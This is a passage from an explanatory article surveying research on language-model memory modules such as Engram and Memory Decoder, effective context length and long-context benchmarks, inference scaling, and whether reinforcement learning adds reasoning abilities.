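With the smaller table, the model scored 5.0 points higher on reasoning puzzles but only 1.9 higher on trivia. But the first two models have the same total number of weights, and experts can also store facts, so this comparison changes how a model stores knowledge more than how much it can store. The third model, which does have more storage, gained 1.1 points over the second on trivia and 1.6 on reasoning puzzles, stayed level on competition mathematics and lost 2.4 points on short programs. Cheng and colleagues think it needed more training, because its advantage in predicting text was still growing when training ended. Since they trained only one model of each kind, differences of a point or two may also be due to chance.

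A table can't fully replace the experts. In smaller experiments, prediction was best when the table got 20–25% of the weights that are idle for any given token, and it got worse as the table's share grew further. Adding a table without removing anything also improved prediction, and the improvement grew smoothly as the table went from about 258,000 entries to 10 million. Forecasting scores from training compute alone would miss both kinds of improvement, because the compute stays the same.

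### Does a lookup free layers for reasoning?

Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain on reasoning puzzles to the early layers no longer having to work out what a phrase means. They reproduce an example in which a model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the word "Wales", the first two layers represent a part of the United Kingdom, the fourth represents a royal title, and only the sixth represents Diana herself. If a table supplies the meaning of the phrase at the second layer, the later layers can start on the problem sooner. Since a single pass has a fixed number of layers, this would work like adding layers to the network.

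Some measurements fit this account. Cheng and colleagues compared the internal states of the two equal-sized models and found that the fifth layer of the Engram model most resembled about the twelfth layer of the model without a table. In a smaller model, a single table worked best at layer 2 and less well in later layers, where earlier layers would already have done the table's work. *Lngram* (2026), a paper from a separate group on a related lookup method, also reports that representations typical of deeper layers form earlier. The 2019 paper on product keys found that a 12-layer model with one memory predicted text better than a 24-layer model without one.

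None of this shows that the later layers use the freed capacity for reasoning. Cheng and colleagues compared the layers at the last word of names, where a phrase table should help most. *Lngram* doesn't settle the question either, because in its test of different phrase lengths the models scored 24–26% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%.

When Cheng and colleagues turned off the table in the finished model, the model kept 29–44% of its scores on factual tests and 81–93% on reading comprehension. So the table held much of the factual knowledge. But a model trained with a table may also do worse without it because part of its usual input is missing. They therefore focused on the tests affected most and least, and drew no conclusion about reasoning.

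The reasoning gains might also arise because the Engram model is slightly better at predicting text in general. To check this, Cheng and colleagues took an earlier version of the Engram model that predicted text only as well as the finished model without a table. After the same extra training on long texts, the Engram version scored 87.2 on following chains of variable assignments, while the model without a table scored 77.0. This suggests that the lookup itself helps, perhaps because it leaves attention with fewer nearby words to combine. Cheng and colleagues didn't make the same comparison for the reasoning puzzles or mathematics.

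It is also unclear whether the facts in the table matter. *NGM* (2026) describes a module with no trained table, which averages a trained model's existing vectors for the latest few tokens and feeds the result back into the model. The paper reports substantial gains in code generation and complex reasoning across six language models. If these gains hold up, part of the benefit comes from having neighbouring words already combined, without any new knowledge. *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026) is consistent with this, since its table helped when addressed by longer phrases but contributed little when addressed by single tokens.

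*Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) reports a negative result from two language models that Vollmer built alone. Both started training with an Engram-style table, but the gates closed during training. Deleting the larger model's table of 1.77 billion weights changed its prediction error by less than 0.001 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of that error. But 17 of the model's 20 layers already contain a filter over the latest four tokens, which may do the same job as the table. A software fault also caused training to use a different optimizer from the one Vollmer had chosen, and he makes all his conclusions about the design conditional on this. After further training, the larger model ranked second of 30 in mathematics without its table but trailed in factual recall, so a model can evidently be good at mathematics and poor at recall.

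Several experiments could refute the explanation. One is to train the same model with a table of fixed random numbers. If that table raised a language model's reasoning scores as much as a trained one, the stored content couldn't be the cause. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) includes a similar control for image models. In those models, the module saved compute but didn't by itself improve quality. Another experiment is to add ordinary layers to the model without a table. If the extra layers didn't raise the scores that Engram raises, greater effective depth would be a poor explanation.

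Following a ball under cups would be a more specific test. Suppose the cups have long, familiar names, such as "Princess of Wales", and the model must answer immediately. If the lookup frees layers, an Engram model should follow more swaps than an equal model without a table. Most of this advantage should disappear when the names are single letters, because there is nothing to look up. If the advantage were just as large with letters, the explanation would be wrong.

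### Does memory replace size or add to it?

Stored knowledge should help larger models less if it gives a model the same abilities as added size, and more if larger models are better at using it. Economists would call stored knowledge a substitute for model size in the first case and a complement to it in the second.

Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, tested this with a memory that is itself a full language model. To train it, they used an existing model to find, for each position in a text collection of 207 billion tokens, the most similar positions elsewhere, and recorded which tokens followed them. The memory learned to predict these records as well as the actual next token, so it needs no search in use. It runs beside an unchanged base model, and software mixes their predictions:

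p = (1 − α) p(base) + α p(memory).

The weight given to the memory, α, is set separately for most tasks. Attaching a memory of 6.9 billion parameters raised the average score over 17 tests by 4.56 points for a base model with 1.4 billion parameters, by 3.67 points at 2.8 billion and by 1.49 points at 6.9 billion. The three combined systems scored almost the same, at 37.3, 37.6 and 37.8, and even a base model with 410 million parameters rose from 29.9 to 37.3. The size of the base model hardly mattered once the memory was attached, because the memory largely determined the answers. For the largest pair, the best α on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and ARC-Challenge was 1, which means the memory answered alone. The smaller gains for larger base models are therefore not clear evidence that memory substitutes for base model size.

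The smallest pair had 39% fewer weights than a single model with 12 billion weights and scored slightly higher. However, each memory started as an already trained model of the same size and was then trained on another 300 billion tokens, so that pair took more training compute than the 12-billion model. Unlike a lookup table, the memory also has to run all its weights for every token.

When Wei and colleagues made the memory as large as the base model, the gain was almost the same at all three model sizes, at 1.60, 1.60 and 1.49 points. On average, scores rose by 2.0 points on knowledge tests and 1.2 on general tests. These models are too weak to show much about reasoning. On LogiQA, a four-option logic test, they all scored below the 25% expected from guessing, and the best α for the two larger pairs was zero.

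Their tests of memories for particular fields suggest that a memory substitutes for model size where a larger model would have known more anyway. They attached memories of 1.7 billion weights to Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. In finance, scores without the memory rose from 23 to 44 as the models got larger, and the gain from the memory fell from 6.8 points to 3.0. In biology, models of every size scored only 4–6 without the memory, and the memory added 14–18 points. The biology memory had also been trained on examples of the same tasks, so it may have supplied the expected form of answer as well as knowledge.

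Berges and colleagues' results also show no consistent trend across model sizes. They added a million entries to models with 134 million to 1.3 billion weights, using longer entries in the larger models. The gain on TriviaQA was 10–12 points at every size. From the smallest model to the largest, the gain grew from 2.3 to 5.9 points on Natural Questions and shrank from 4.2 to 2.8 on HotpotQA.

*ASCENT* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much stronger increase with size, but from external memory that holds facts about the text at hand. The test, BABILong, takes a short story about people moving objects, hides it in 16,000 tokens of a book, and then asks where an object is. Before the question arrives, a program uses hand-written patterns to record who went where and who holds what. It then passes the few relevant facts to an unchanged Qwen2.5 model. Zhang increased the number of facts along with the size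 of the model.

| Model size | Facts supplied | Score alone | Score with memory | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1 | 5.6% | 16.1% | 10.5 |
| 1.5B | 2 | 18.9% | 97.8% | 78.9 |
| 3B | 3 | 16.1% | 98.8% | 82.6 |
| 7B | 4 | 33.3% | 100% | 66.8 |

The gain falls at 7 billion weights only because the score can't exceed 100%. The large rise between the two smallest models is harder to interpret, because these questions depend on two or three events in the story and the smallest model received a single fact. Zhang separated the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of information in another experiment. Models of three sizes each received the same three amounts of information and had to add two hidden numbers. With the same extra information, larger models showed a greater increase in the probability they gave to the right sum. For SmolLM2, another family of models, the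 difference was too uncertain to tell whether larger models gained more.

Memory Decoder and *ASCENT* are consistent with each other because their memories require different things of the base model. Wei and colleagues' memory makes its own predictions, which help even if the base model can't interpret them. Zhang's facts help only a model that can read and apply them, and even a larger model couldn't have learned in training where a character in a new story left the milk.

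Zhang's result also depends heavily on the program that selects the facts. When he instead filled the same number of slots with the most recent sentences, or with the results of a keyword search or a search by meaning, the models with up to 3 billion weights scored 5 to 18 points lower than with no memory. His program tracks each object through the story before the model sees the question, so it does much of the reasoning the test is meant to measure.

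## Can a model reason over everything that fits in its context window?

An advertised context window is the longest input that a model accepts. Its effective context length is the longest input at which it still does a given task well enough, which is often much shorter and varies by task. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a practical guide, separates three operations on a long input: retrieving a passage, aggregating evidence from many passages, and chaining facts so that each step depends on the result of the last. In the model tested there, retrieval stayed perfect up to 28,000 tokens and aggregation stayed at 90% or above, but accuracy on a chaining task, tracking a value through six steps, had fallen to about 30% by 16,000 tokens.

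### One fact or twenty

Suppose the files of a company with twenty offices fill most of a model's context window, and the model finds any particular fact in them 98% of the time. To answer "What rent do we pay in Leeds?", the model needs only one fact, which it finds in 98% of attempts. To answer "What rent do we pay in total?", it needs the rents of all twenty offices. If the misses are independent, it finds all twenty in 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of attempts. In the other third, its total is wrong even if it adds correctly.

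The figure depends on whether the misses tend to happen together. If the model either finds every rent or misses every rent, it finds all twenty 98% of the time. If it never misses two in the same attempt, it finds all twenty only 60% of the time. If the misses are independent, it would have to find each rent 99.9% of the time to find all twenty in 98% of attempts.

A test of single facts can therefore hide most of the damage that length does. Say the model finds each fact 99.5% of the time in a short input and 98% of the time in a long one. Its score on one-fact questions falls by 1.5 points, which could pass for noise, but its chance of having all twenty facts falls from 90% to 67%. The model reasons as well as before in this example, and yet its answers to questions that need reasoning get much worse. (Errors also compound over the steps of a long task, even when the model has every fact.)

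### From hidden sentences to harder searches

In the first popular test of long inputs, called "needle in a haystack", a model has to retrieve a fact from one sentence hidden in a long run of unrelated essays. "Lost in the Middle", a 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues at Stanford, found that models did well when the information was near the beginning or end of the input and badly when it was in the middle (summarised in *The Memory Problem*, an article about research on long contexts).

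RULER, a set of tests from 2024, added tasks that need more than one fact. *You don't need long context* lists its thirteen tasks: eight kinds of needle search, one task of tracking variables, two aggregation tasks of picking out the most frequent words, and two of answering questions by joining facts. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer set of tests, replaced RULER's aggregation tasks because the best models already scored close to the maximum.

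Many needle tests also allow a shortcut, because the hidden sentence and the question share words. NoLiMa, published in 2025, removes most of this overlap. For example, a question could ask which character has been to Paris when the text only mentions that one climbed the Eiffel Tower, so the model has to search by meaning instead of matching words. According to *The Memory Problem*, 11 of the 12 models tested scored less than half as well at 32,000 tokens as on short inputs. The tests with shared words had therefore overstated how much of the window these models could use, even for finding one fact.

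### Why a longer input can hurt

One explanation is that attention, whose proportions must add up to one, spreads over more tokens. Suppose that one relevant token has a match score 10 higher than each of n irrelevant tokens. Its share of attention is then

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n),

which is 96% with a thousand irrelevant tokens, 18% with a hundred thousand and 2% with a million. To keep the same share, the difference in scores has to grow by about 2.3 every time the input gets ten times longer. *The Memory Problem* calls this dilution "a fundamental architectural constraint", but that is too strong. Training can produce larger differences in scores, and some designs attend to only a selection of the tokens.

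Distractors are a more serious problem than filler because they resemble the right passage. In the same formula, a token whose score is only 1 lower than the right token's gets 37% as much attention, so three such tokens together get more attention than the right one. A longer input usually contains more of these near matches. Finding the rent for the Leeds office is harder if the files also contain last year's rent, a rejected offer and the rent for an office in Leicester.

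Models may also have trained on too few long inputs, since most available documents are short. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) proposes that models adapt mainly to short and medium contexts and fail beyond a threshold. In its experiments, scores fell from about 0.55 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the inputs still fitted in a window of 128,000 tokens. The experiments used each text at its natural length, without padding or cuts. This avoids artificial inputs, but longer texts may also come with harder questions, so the drop doesn't show that length was the cause. He and Wu's string-reversal experiment shows more clearly that a rule learned on short inputs can fail on longer ones, though in a much smaller model.

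In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate length from the other causes. They took short problems that models could already solve, put the necessary information at the start of the input and the question at the end, and filled the space between them with essays. In their simplest task, the model received the values of 50 variables and had to add three of them. In separate runs, they asked the models to recite the information and the question, and accepted only exact matches.

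Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, could find and copy text in a long input but often couldn't use it to solve problems. With about 7,000 tokens of input, its accuracy on the sums fell from 96% to under 40%, while its recitation score fell by only 8%. On MMLU, the exam covering many subjects, it could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

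Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank spaces, which contain almost nothing to distract a model, and performance still dropped. In one example, the problem stated that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 + 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model correctly worked out that x2 was 100, but three steps later it wrote that the value of x2 was unknown.

Performance also dropped when they blocked attention to everything except the information and the question. No other token could take a share of attention, so neither dilution nor distraction can explain this drop. The likely cause is the distance between the information and the question. But performance dropped similarly when they put the information immediately before the question, where distance can't be the cause. So length seems to hurt performance in more than one way.

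The effect was much weaker in larger models. With 30,000 spaces, OpenAI's GPT-4o still got every sum right and lost 7.0 points on school mathematics and 1.0 on MMLU. Google's Gemini gained 6.2 points on the same mathematics problems. The results for Claude 3.5 are hard to use because the published table gives identical figures for two different tasks. These experiments show that length alone can damage reasoning, but the large losses come mostly from small, old models.

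As a remedy, Du and colleagues had the model first recite the relevant information, then gave it a new, short prompt with only that information and the question. This raised GPT-4o's scores on RULER by up to 4%, a small gain because GPT-4o was already doing well on this test.

### What newer models can and can't do

Models have nearly solved at least one test of finding an item among several similar ones. In OpenAI's MRCR, a model is given a long conversation in which a user asks for essays, poems and other texts, and must then reproduce a particular one. The hardest version contains eight easily confused items. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the best score at any reasoning setting.

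| Length of input | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000–512,000 tokens | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000–1 million tokens | 73.8% | 96.3% |

In *GPT-6 Astra*, a short comment on the release, Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the continuing challenges of long contexts. That seems fair for retrieval, if others can reproduce the scores. But the scores come from the only long-context test in OpenAI's table, which requires Astra to copy an existing text and doesn't measure how well it combines twenty facts.

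Tests of other models from earlier in 2026 do cover such tasks. Huang and colleagues tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens. Their retrieval test was also an eight-needle MRCR, and their aggregation test scatters related facts through the input. In their reasoning test, the model gets a list of the links in a network and must find, for example, which points lie a given number of steps from a starting point. Other tests cover more practical work, such as answering questions from documents and understanding code.

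Each ability's score was averaged over two ranges of lengths, one up to 128,000 tokens and the other up to a million. Lengths from 512,000 to a million tokens get about half the weight in the wider average. Overall scores were on average 24.3% lower over the wider range, with losses ranging from 8.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning. A third component of the overall score comes from tests whose length doesn't change, so the average loss on the other tests was larger than 24.3%.

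Some of this loss occurred because the test software cut out the middle of any input longer than a model's window. GPT-5.2's 400,000-token window partly explains why its retrieval score fell from 88.2 to 47.3. But Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts about a million tokens, and its score fell from 85.0 to 49.7. Its scores imply an average of about 45 on inputs between 128,000 and a million tokens long.

Good scores on the basic operations also didn't guarantee good scores on the practical tests. Up to 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 ranked third on retrieval, aggregation and reasoning, but twelfth on the practical tests. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked eighteenth on the basic operations but sixth on the practical tests.

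*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) varies the difficulty of a task while keeping its length at about 128,000 tokens. The input is a list of some 26,000 random eight-letter strings, and the model has to find the only run of five neighbouring strings in alphabetical order. In one variant, the model has to find the longest alphabetical run instead, which has the same answer but requires it to rule out everything else. Another variant adds eight decoys, each with a single pair of strings in the wrong order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the high reasoning setting.

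| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the run of five | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Find the longest run | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Find the run of five among scattered decoys | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Find the run of five with the decoys grouped around it | 98 | 70 | 64 |

The last two rows have the same length and number of decoys, so neither can explain the difference between 1% and 98%. Jain and Velingker suggest that grouped decoys form a distinctive region, which the model can find and then check carefully, whereas it has to check carefully everywhere when the decoys are scattered.

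Most failures occurred because the model reached its limit of 16,000 output tokens, far too few to copy out the list and check it. Raising the limit to 128,000 increased the rate at which GPT-5.4 found the run of five from 62% to 92%. But its score at the larger limit fell to 10% when Jain and Velingker used shorter strings, fitting about 60,000 into the same number of tokens. When they raised Opus's limit to 64,000 on five questions where it had run out of tokens, it either ran out again or wrote 50,000–60,000 tokens before refusing to answer.

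This weakness comes from what the models have learned to do with a long input, not from the limits of a transformer's single pass. Whether two neighbouring strings are in order doesn't depend on any other pair, so a network could check all the pairs in parallel, which wide, shallow circuits do well. The scattered decoys also did much less damage in lists of words from real documents, where Opus fell from 61% to 49% and GPT-5.4 stayed at 36%. But finding the longest run was still hard in those lists, with Opus at 20% and GPT-5.4 at 7%.

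Models also do worse with longer inputs in ordinary use. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents, and every one did worse with 128,000 tokens than with 32,000, by a median of 10.4 percentage points. Much of the drop came from invented answers about things the documents didn't contain. For GLM 4.5 Air, the rate of such answers rose from 3.4% to 12.4%. More text makes the right passage harder to find, and it also gives a model more material for a plausible mistake.

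*CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn something new from their context and apply it. All the models did worse as the context grew. GPT-5.1, the strongest at long contexts, solved 16.2% of the tasks above 32,000 tokens. Longer contexts in this test also contain more to learn, so the decline reflects both length and difficulty. More reasoning effort made little difference below 4,000 tokens but helped more models on longer inputs.

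Leading models from the first half of 2026 therefore still had the older failures, though on longer inputs and harder tasks than in 2023. No one has yet published Astra's results on tests that require combining and checking many facts, so it is unknown whether Astra has the same failures.

### Does a model do better if it reads less?

If length itself does harm, a model might reason better over a small, well-chosen part of the input. *You don't need long context* tests this by storing the documents as files instead of putting them in the context in full. The model can search the files for words and read short passages, but its context is capped, here at 16,000 tokens.

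| Test | Model | Full input | Selective reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning across documents (AA-LCR) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Reports, legal cases and papers (LOONG) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1 | 79.3 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| Mixed long-input questions (LongBench v2) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.0 | 67.6 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.8 | 72.6 |

AA-LCR's inputs average about 100,000 tokens, and many of its questions require evidence from several documents. Opus did much better when it never saw most of that text, so the difficulty of the questions can't fully explain its low score with the full input. But the comparison changes more than the input length, because the selective reader also gets search tools and can work in several rounds, looking up a second fact once it knows the first. Sol gained much less from selective reading, perhaps because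 it was already better at using the full input.

*AgentLongBench* (2026) reports the opposite result for puzzles that require a model to combine every constraint it has learned so far. At most lengths, a model with its full history in context did better than the same model with a memory system, and a standard method that fetches only matching passages did worse still. Leaving out irrelevant passages saves attention, but in these puzzles any missing constraint can make the deduction fail. Even with full context, GPT-4.1 scored below 30 at a million tokens, though Grok 4.1 stayed above 50 at two million.

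*MemOnce* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2026) builds selective reading into the model itself. It divides the history into segments and stores only the last layer's vectors for the final eighth of each segment, instead of a full KV cache. Those vectors already contain information from earlier tokens. The system compares each new question with the stored vectors and selects the 64 chunks that match best. It adds the most recent vectors, and small networks convert the selection into keys and values for each attention layer.

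The system makes this selection once per question and can leave everything else in ordinary memory or on disk. With a million tokens of history, the cache on the chip takes about 25 MB, while a standard cache takes more than 32 GB. Nie and colleagues added MemOnce to the small model Qwen3.5-4B and compared the combination with the same model reading its full history.

| Memory test | Approximate length | Full context | MemOnce |
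|---|---|---|---|
| MemBench | 4,000 | 82.6 | 84.3 |
| LoCoMo | 21,000 | 69.6 | 67.0 |
| LongMemEval | 115,000 | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| PersonaMem | 128,000 | 43.5 | 53.6 |
| PersonaMem | 1,000,000 | 33.6 | 48.0 |
| Average | | 54.3 | 60.1 |

The compressed memory did better on average, and its lead was largest on the longest history. It contains less information than the full cache, so the full-context model must have failed to use much of what it had. Nie and colleagues attribute the gain to leaving out irrelevant history, which would otherwise dilute attention. But MemOnce also received extra training for its memory, which could explain part of the gain. With a 2-billion-weight model, its average lead was only 1.8 points, and it fell behind on both LoCoMo and LongMemEval.

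These are mainly tests of remembering past conversations. With 32,000 tokens of history loaded, MemOnce averaged 66.0 across MMLU, a school mathematics test and a hard science exam, against 65.9 for the original model, so the memory neither harmed nor improved reasoning. MemOnce selects chunks once, by their similarity to the question, so it may miss a fact whose relevance becomes clear only after the model has found another. Nie and colleagues haven't yet tested MemOnce on long programming tasks or on models with more than 4 billion weights. Larger models may gain less from it if, like Sol, they already use a long input well.

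## What does longer thinking add, and what does it cost in memory?

A model's chain of thought takes up space in the context window, just as documents do, so thinking for longer uses working memory as well as compute.

### One long attempt or many attempts

A model can use more inference compute on a question in two basic ways. In serial scaling, it writes one longer chain of thought. In parallel scaling, it attempts the question several times from the start, and software then picks one of the answers, often the most common.

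In one long chain, each step can build on the last, so the model can carry out more dependent steps, as the theorems on chain of thought describe. If a ball under a cup moves through a thousand swaps, sixteen chains that each stop after a hundred won't find it. Separate attempts help when a model can do every step but makes occasional mistakes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

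1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Researchers call this measure pass@k. With a success rate of only 1%, it is 63% for 100 attempts and 92% for 256.

To benefit from this, someone has to recognise the right answer when it turns up, for example by running tests on a program. A vote needs no such check, but it picks the right answer only if that answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model is right in 30% of its attempts and its wrong answers are all different, a vote over many attempts will almost always pick the right answer. But if it gives the same wrong answer in 40% of its attempts, adding more attempts makes the vote more likely to pick that wrong answer.

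The two methods also use memory differently. Sixteen chains of 30,000 tokens contain as many tokens as one chain of 480,000, so both end with a KV cache of the same size, about 66 GB for Qwen3-4B. But the model reads the current chain's cache for every new token, so the total number of reads per chain is about half the square of its length. That makes 7 billion reads for the sixteen chains together and 115 billion for the single one. *Inference-Time Hyper-Scaling with KV Cache Compression* (Łańcucki, Staniszewski and colleagues, 2025) uses such reads as a measure of running time, because fetching the cache takes most of the time when chains are long.

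### How much of the gain comes from longer chains?

Developers turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model mainly through reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the tokens that led to right answers more likely. Models trained this way write much longer chains of thought, so their higher scores could come from better reasoning at a given length or from the extra length.

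In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) tried to separate the effect of training from the effect of longer chains. He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote and drew a line through them to estimate what it would score if it wrote only as many tokens as the older model. Ord credits the difference between that estimate and the older model's score to training, and the rest of the gain to longer chains.

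| Test | Gain at equal length, in points | Gain from longer chains, in points | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard competition mathematics (MATH level 5) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Practice problems for a US mathematics competition (OTIS Mock AIME) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the first test, the reasoning model's longest chains were about 30 times as long as the older model's. Two researchers at Epoch AI had earlier tested the reasoning model with its thinking turned off and attributed about half of the gain to training. But Ord points out that even with thinking off, the model wrote about twice as much as the older one.

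Ord's percentages come from one pair of models, and he guessed which model was the starting point. If the real starting point was better than the model he used, the share due to training would be even smaller. A more basic problem is that the gains from training and from longer chains depend on each other. Nobody has shown that the older model would have gained anything from writing 30 times as much, and Ord says that training taught the newer one to use long chains productively. His split is best read as an estimate of how much of the gain requires extra computation every time a user asks a question.

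Scores rise roughly in a straight line when the number of tokens is plotted on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the tokens by the same factor. A curve like this is weak evidence of good reasoning, since repeated guessing can produce one too. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* makes this point about OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, though it guesses that o1 does better than brute force.

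Ord concludes that progress now depends on a cost that, unlike the cost of training, companies can't spread over many users. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini generated 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost.

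Epoch AI also doubts Ord's estimate that RL compute must grow 10,000-fold to match the effect of a 100-fold increase in inference compute. Ord derived it from an o1 chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis, and later training methods may well be more efficient.

Cost per task also rises because models are completing longer tasks, which is less worrying. A ten-hour job costs more than a one-hour job, whether a person or a model does it. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes measuring a model's cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. Gains can continue if new models complete longer tasks at the same fraction, but if each gain requires a larger fraction, people will become cheaper than the model after a few more.

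That article illustrates the argument with invented data. In another article, Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon (the task length at which they succeed half the time) for about 3% of the human cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the models improved. If that is right, most of the recent growth in horizons hasn't come from spending more on the same work.

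### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The dispute about training is partly about pass@k. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL, giving both up to hundreds of attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models they started from caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a math test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

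Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model more likely to take reasoning paths it could already find, but makes some other correct paths too rare to turn up. They found that distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did widen the range of problems the small model could solve.

A base model might also reach the right number by luck with hundreds of attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this measure, the trained models do better than the base models at every number of attempts. But luck probably doesn't explain all of Yue and colleagues' result. They read the base model's solutions to the 25 school problems it solved least often, and found at least one sound chain of thought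 for 24 of them. They also report the same reversal in programming, where an attempt must pass a set of tests.

In mathematics, several later results support the view that RL mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after RL. Before RL, the model solved these problems in 23.5% of attempts, and it solved each one at least once in 64 attempts.

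*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) identified more precisely where training has its effect. The study ran the base version of Qwen3-4B and an RL-trained version side by side on 120 problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition. When the two models' top choices for the next token differed, the software used the trained model's choice. Otherwise, it used the base model's output. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens.

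| What wrote the answer | Right in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own first choice wherever the two disagreed | 14.7% |
| Base model with the trained model's choice wherever they disagreed | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

A few different tokens were enough to change the whole answer. The mixed answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, nearly twice the base model's 3,200, which fits Ord's finding that much of the gain comes with longer chains. The mixture also kept more variety, solving 67.5% of the problems in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

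The base model could evidently do most of the reasoning, but the experiment doesn't show that it could have found the important tokens by itself. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) claims that a base model can match RL on single attempts without further training. The method raises the probability of each whole answer to a power. With a power of 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Zhang and colleagues tried this method with three base models on an easier mathematics test, where it added 2.4 to 3.5 points but stayed roughly 8 to 12 points below RL. On AIME it gave no consistent gain. So RL does more than strengthen a model's existing preferences, at least on hard problems with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

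The best evidence that RL can add an ability comes from puzzles that a model never solved beforehand. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adapts *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model has to write the factory as a program, in a language that the researchers invented and that has only two main kinds of building block. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept tapes that contain a certain sequence of colours. A version of Qwen3-4B solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each, but solved all of them after RL.

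Ordinary RL failed here because a model gets no reward to learn from if it never succeeds. Sun and colleagues first gave partial credit for each test a program passed. This moved the model closer to working programs, though its programs still almost never passed every test. They then rewarded only programs that passed them all. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more training steps, then rose abruptly.

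The original model failed all 12,800 attempts, 128 on each of 100 test puzzles. If the puzzles are about equally hard, its success rate was probably below 0.03%. By any practical version of the strict standard, the trained model had gained a new ability. The ability was narrow, though, because the test puzzles came from the same family as the training puzzles, and part of what the model learned may have been how to write in an unfamiliar language. In related experiments with simulations of bouncing balls, trained models could handle harder versions and combinations of what they had practised, but mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

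The dispute may partly reflect which problems researchers choose. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, suggests that RL only sharpens what a model can already do well, but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that about two thirds of studies in mathematics and programming mainly find better single attempts, while about one third find that a model solves more problems over many attempts. A forecaster can therefore use a base model's pass@k as an early sign of what RL will soon make reliable. A pass@k of zero is weaker evidence, because the model may still succeed after training with partial credit.

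### Unfamiliar rules, applied several times

Outsiders can't be sure what data a large model was trained on, so when it answers correctly, it may be recalling a similar problem. Rodkin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on cellular automata. Each of their automata is a row of 20 cells, each 0 or 1, that changes at every step. A hidden rule determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of the two cells on either side. Five cells can have 32 combinations of values, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules. The model is given ten successive rows and has to predict a later one. None of the rules used in the test appear in the training data.

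To predict the next row, the model has to work out the rule's 32 entries, and the ten rows contain 180 examples of the rule in use. Predicting two rows ahead without an intermediate step is much harder. A cell's value after two steps depends on nine cells, which have 512 possible combinations, and the ten rows provide only 160 examples. That is too few to learn a two-step rule directly, so the model has to find the one-step rule and apply it twice.

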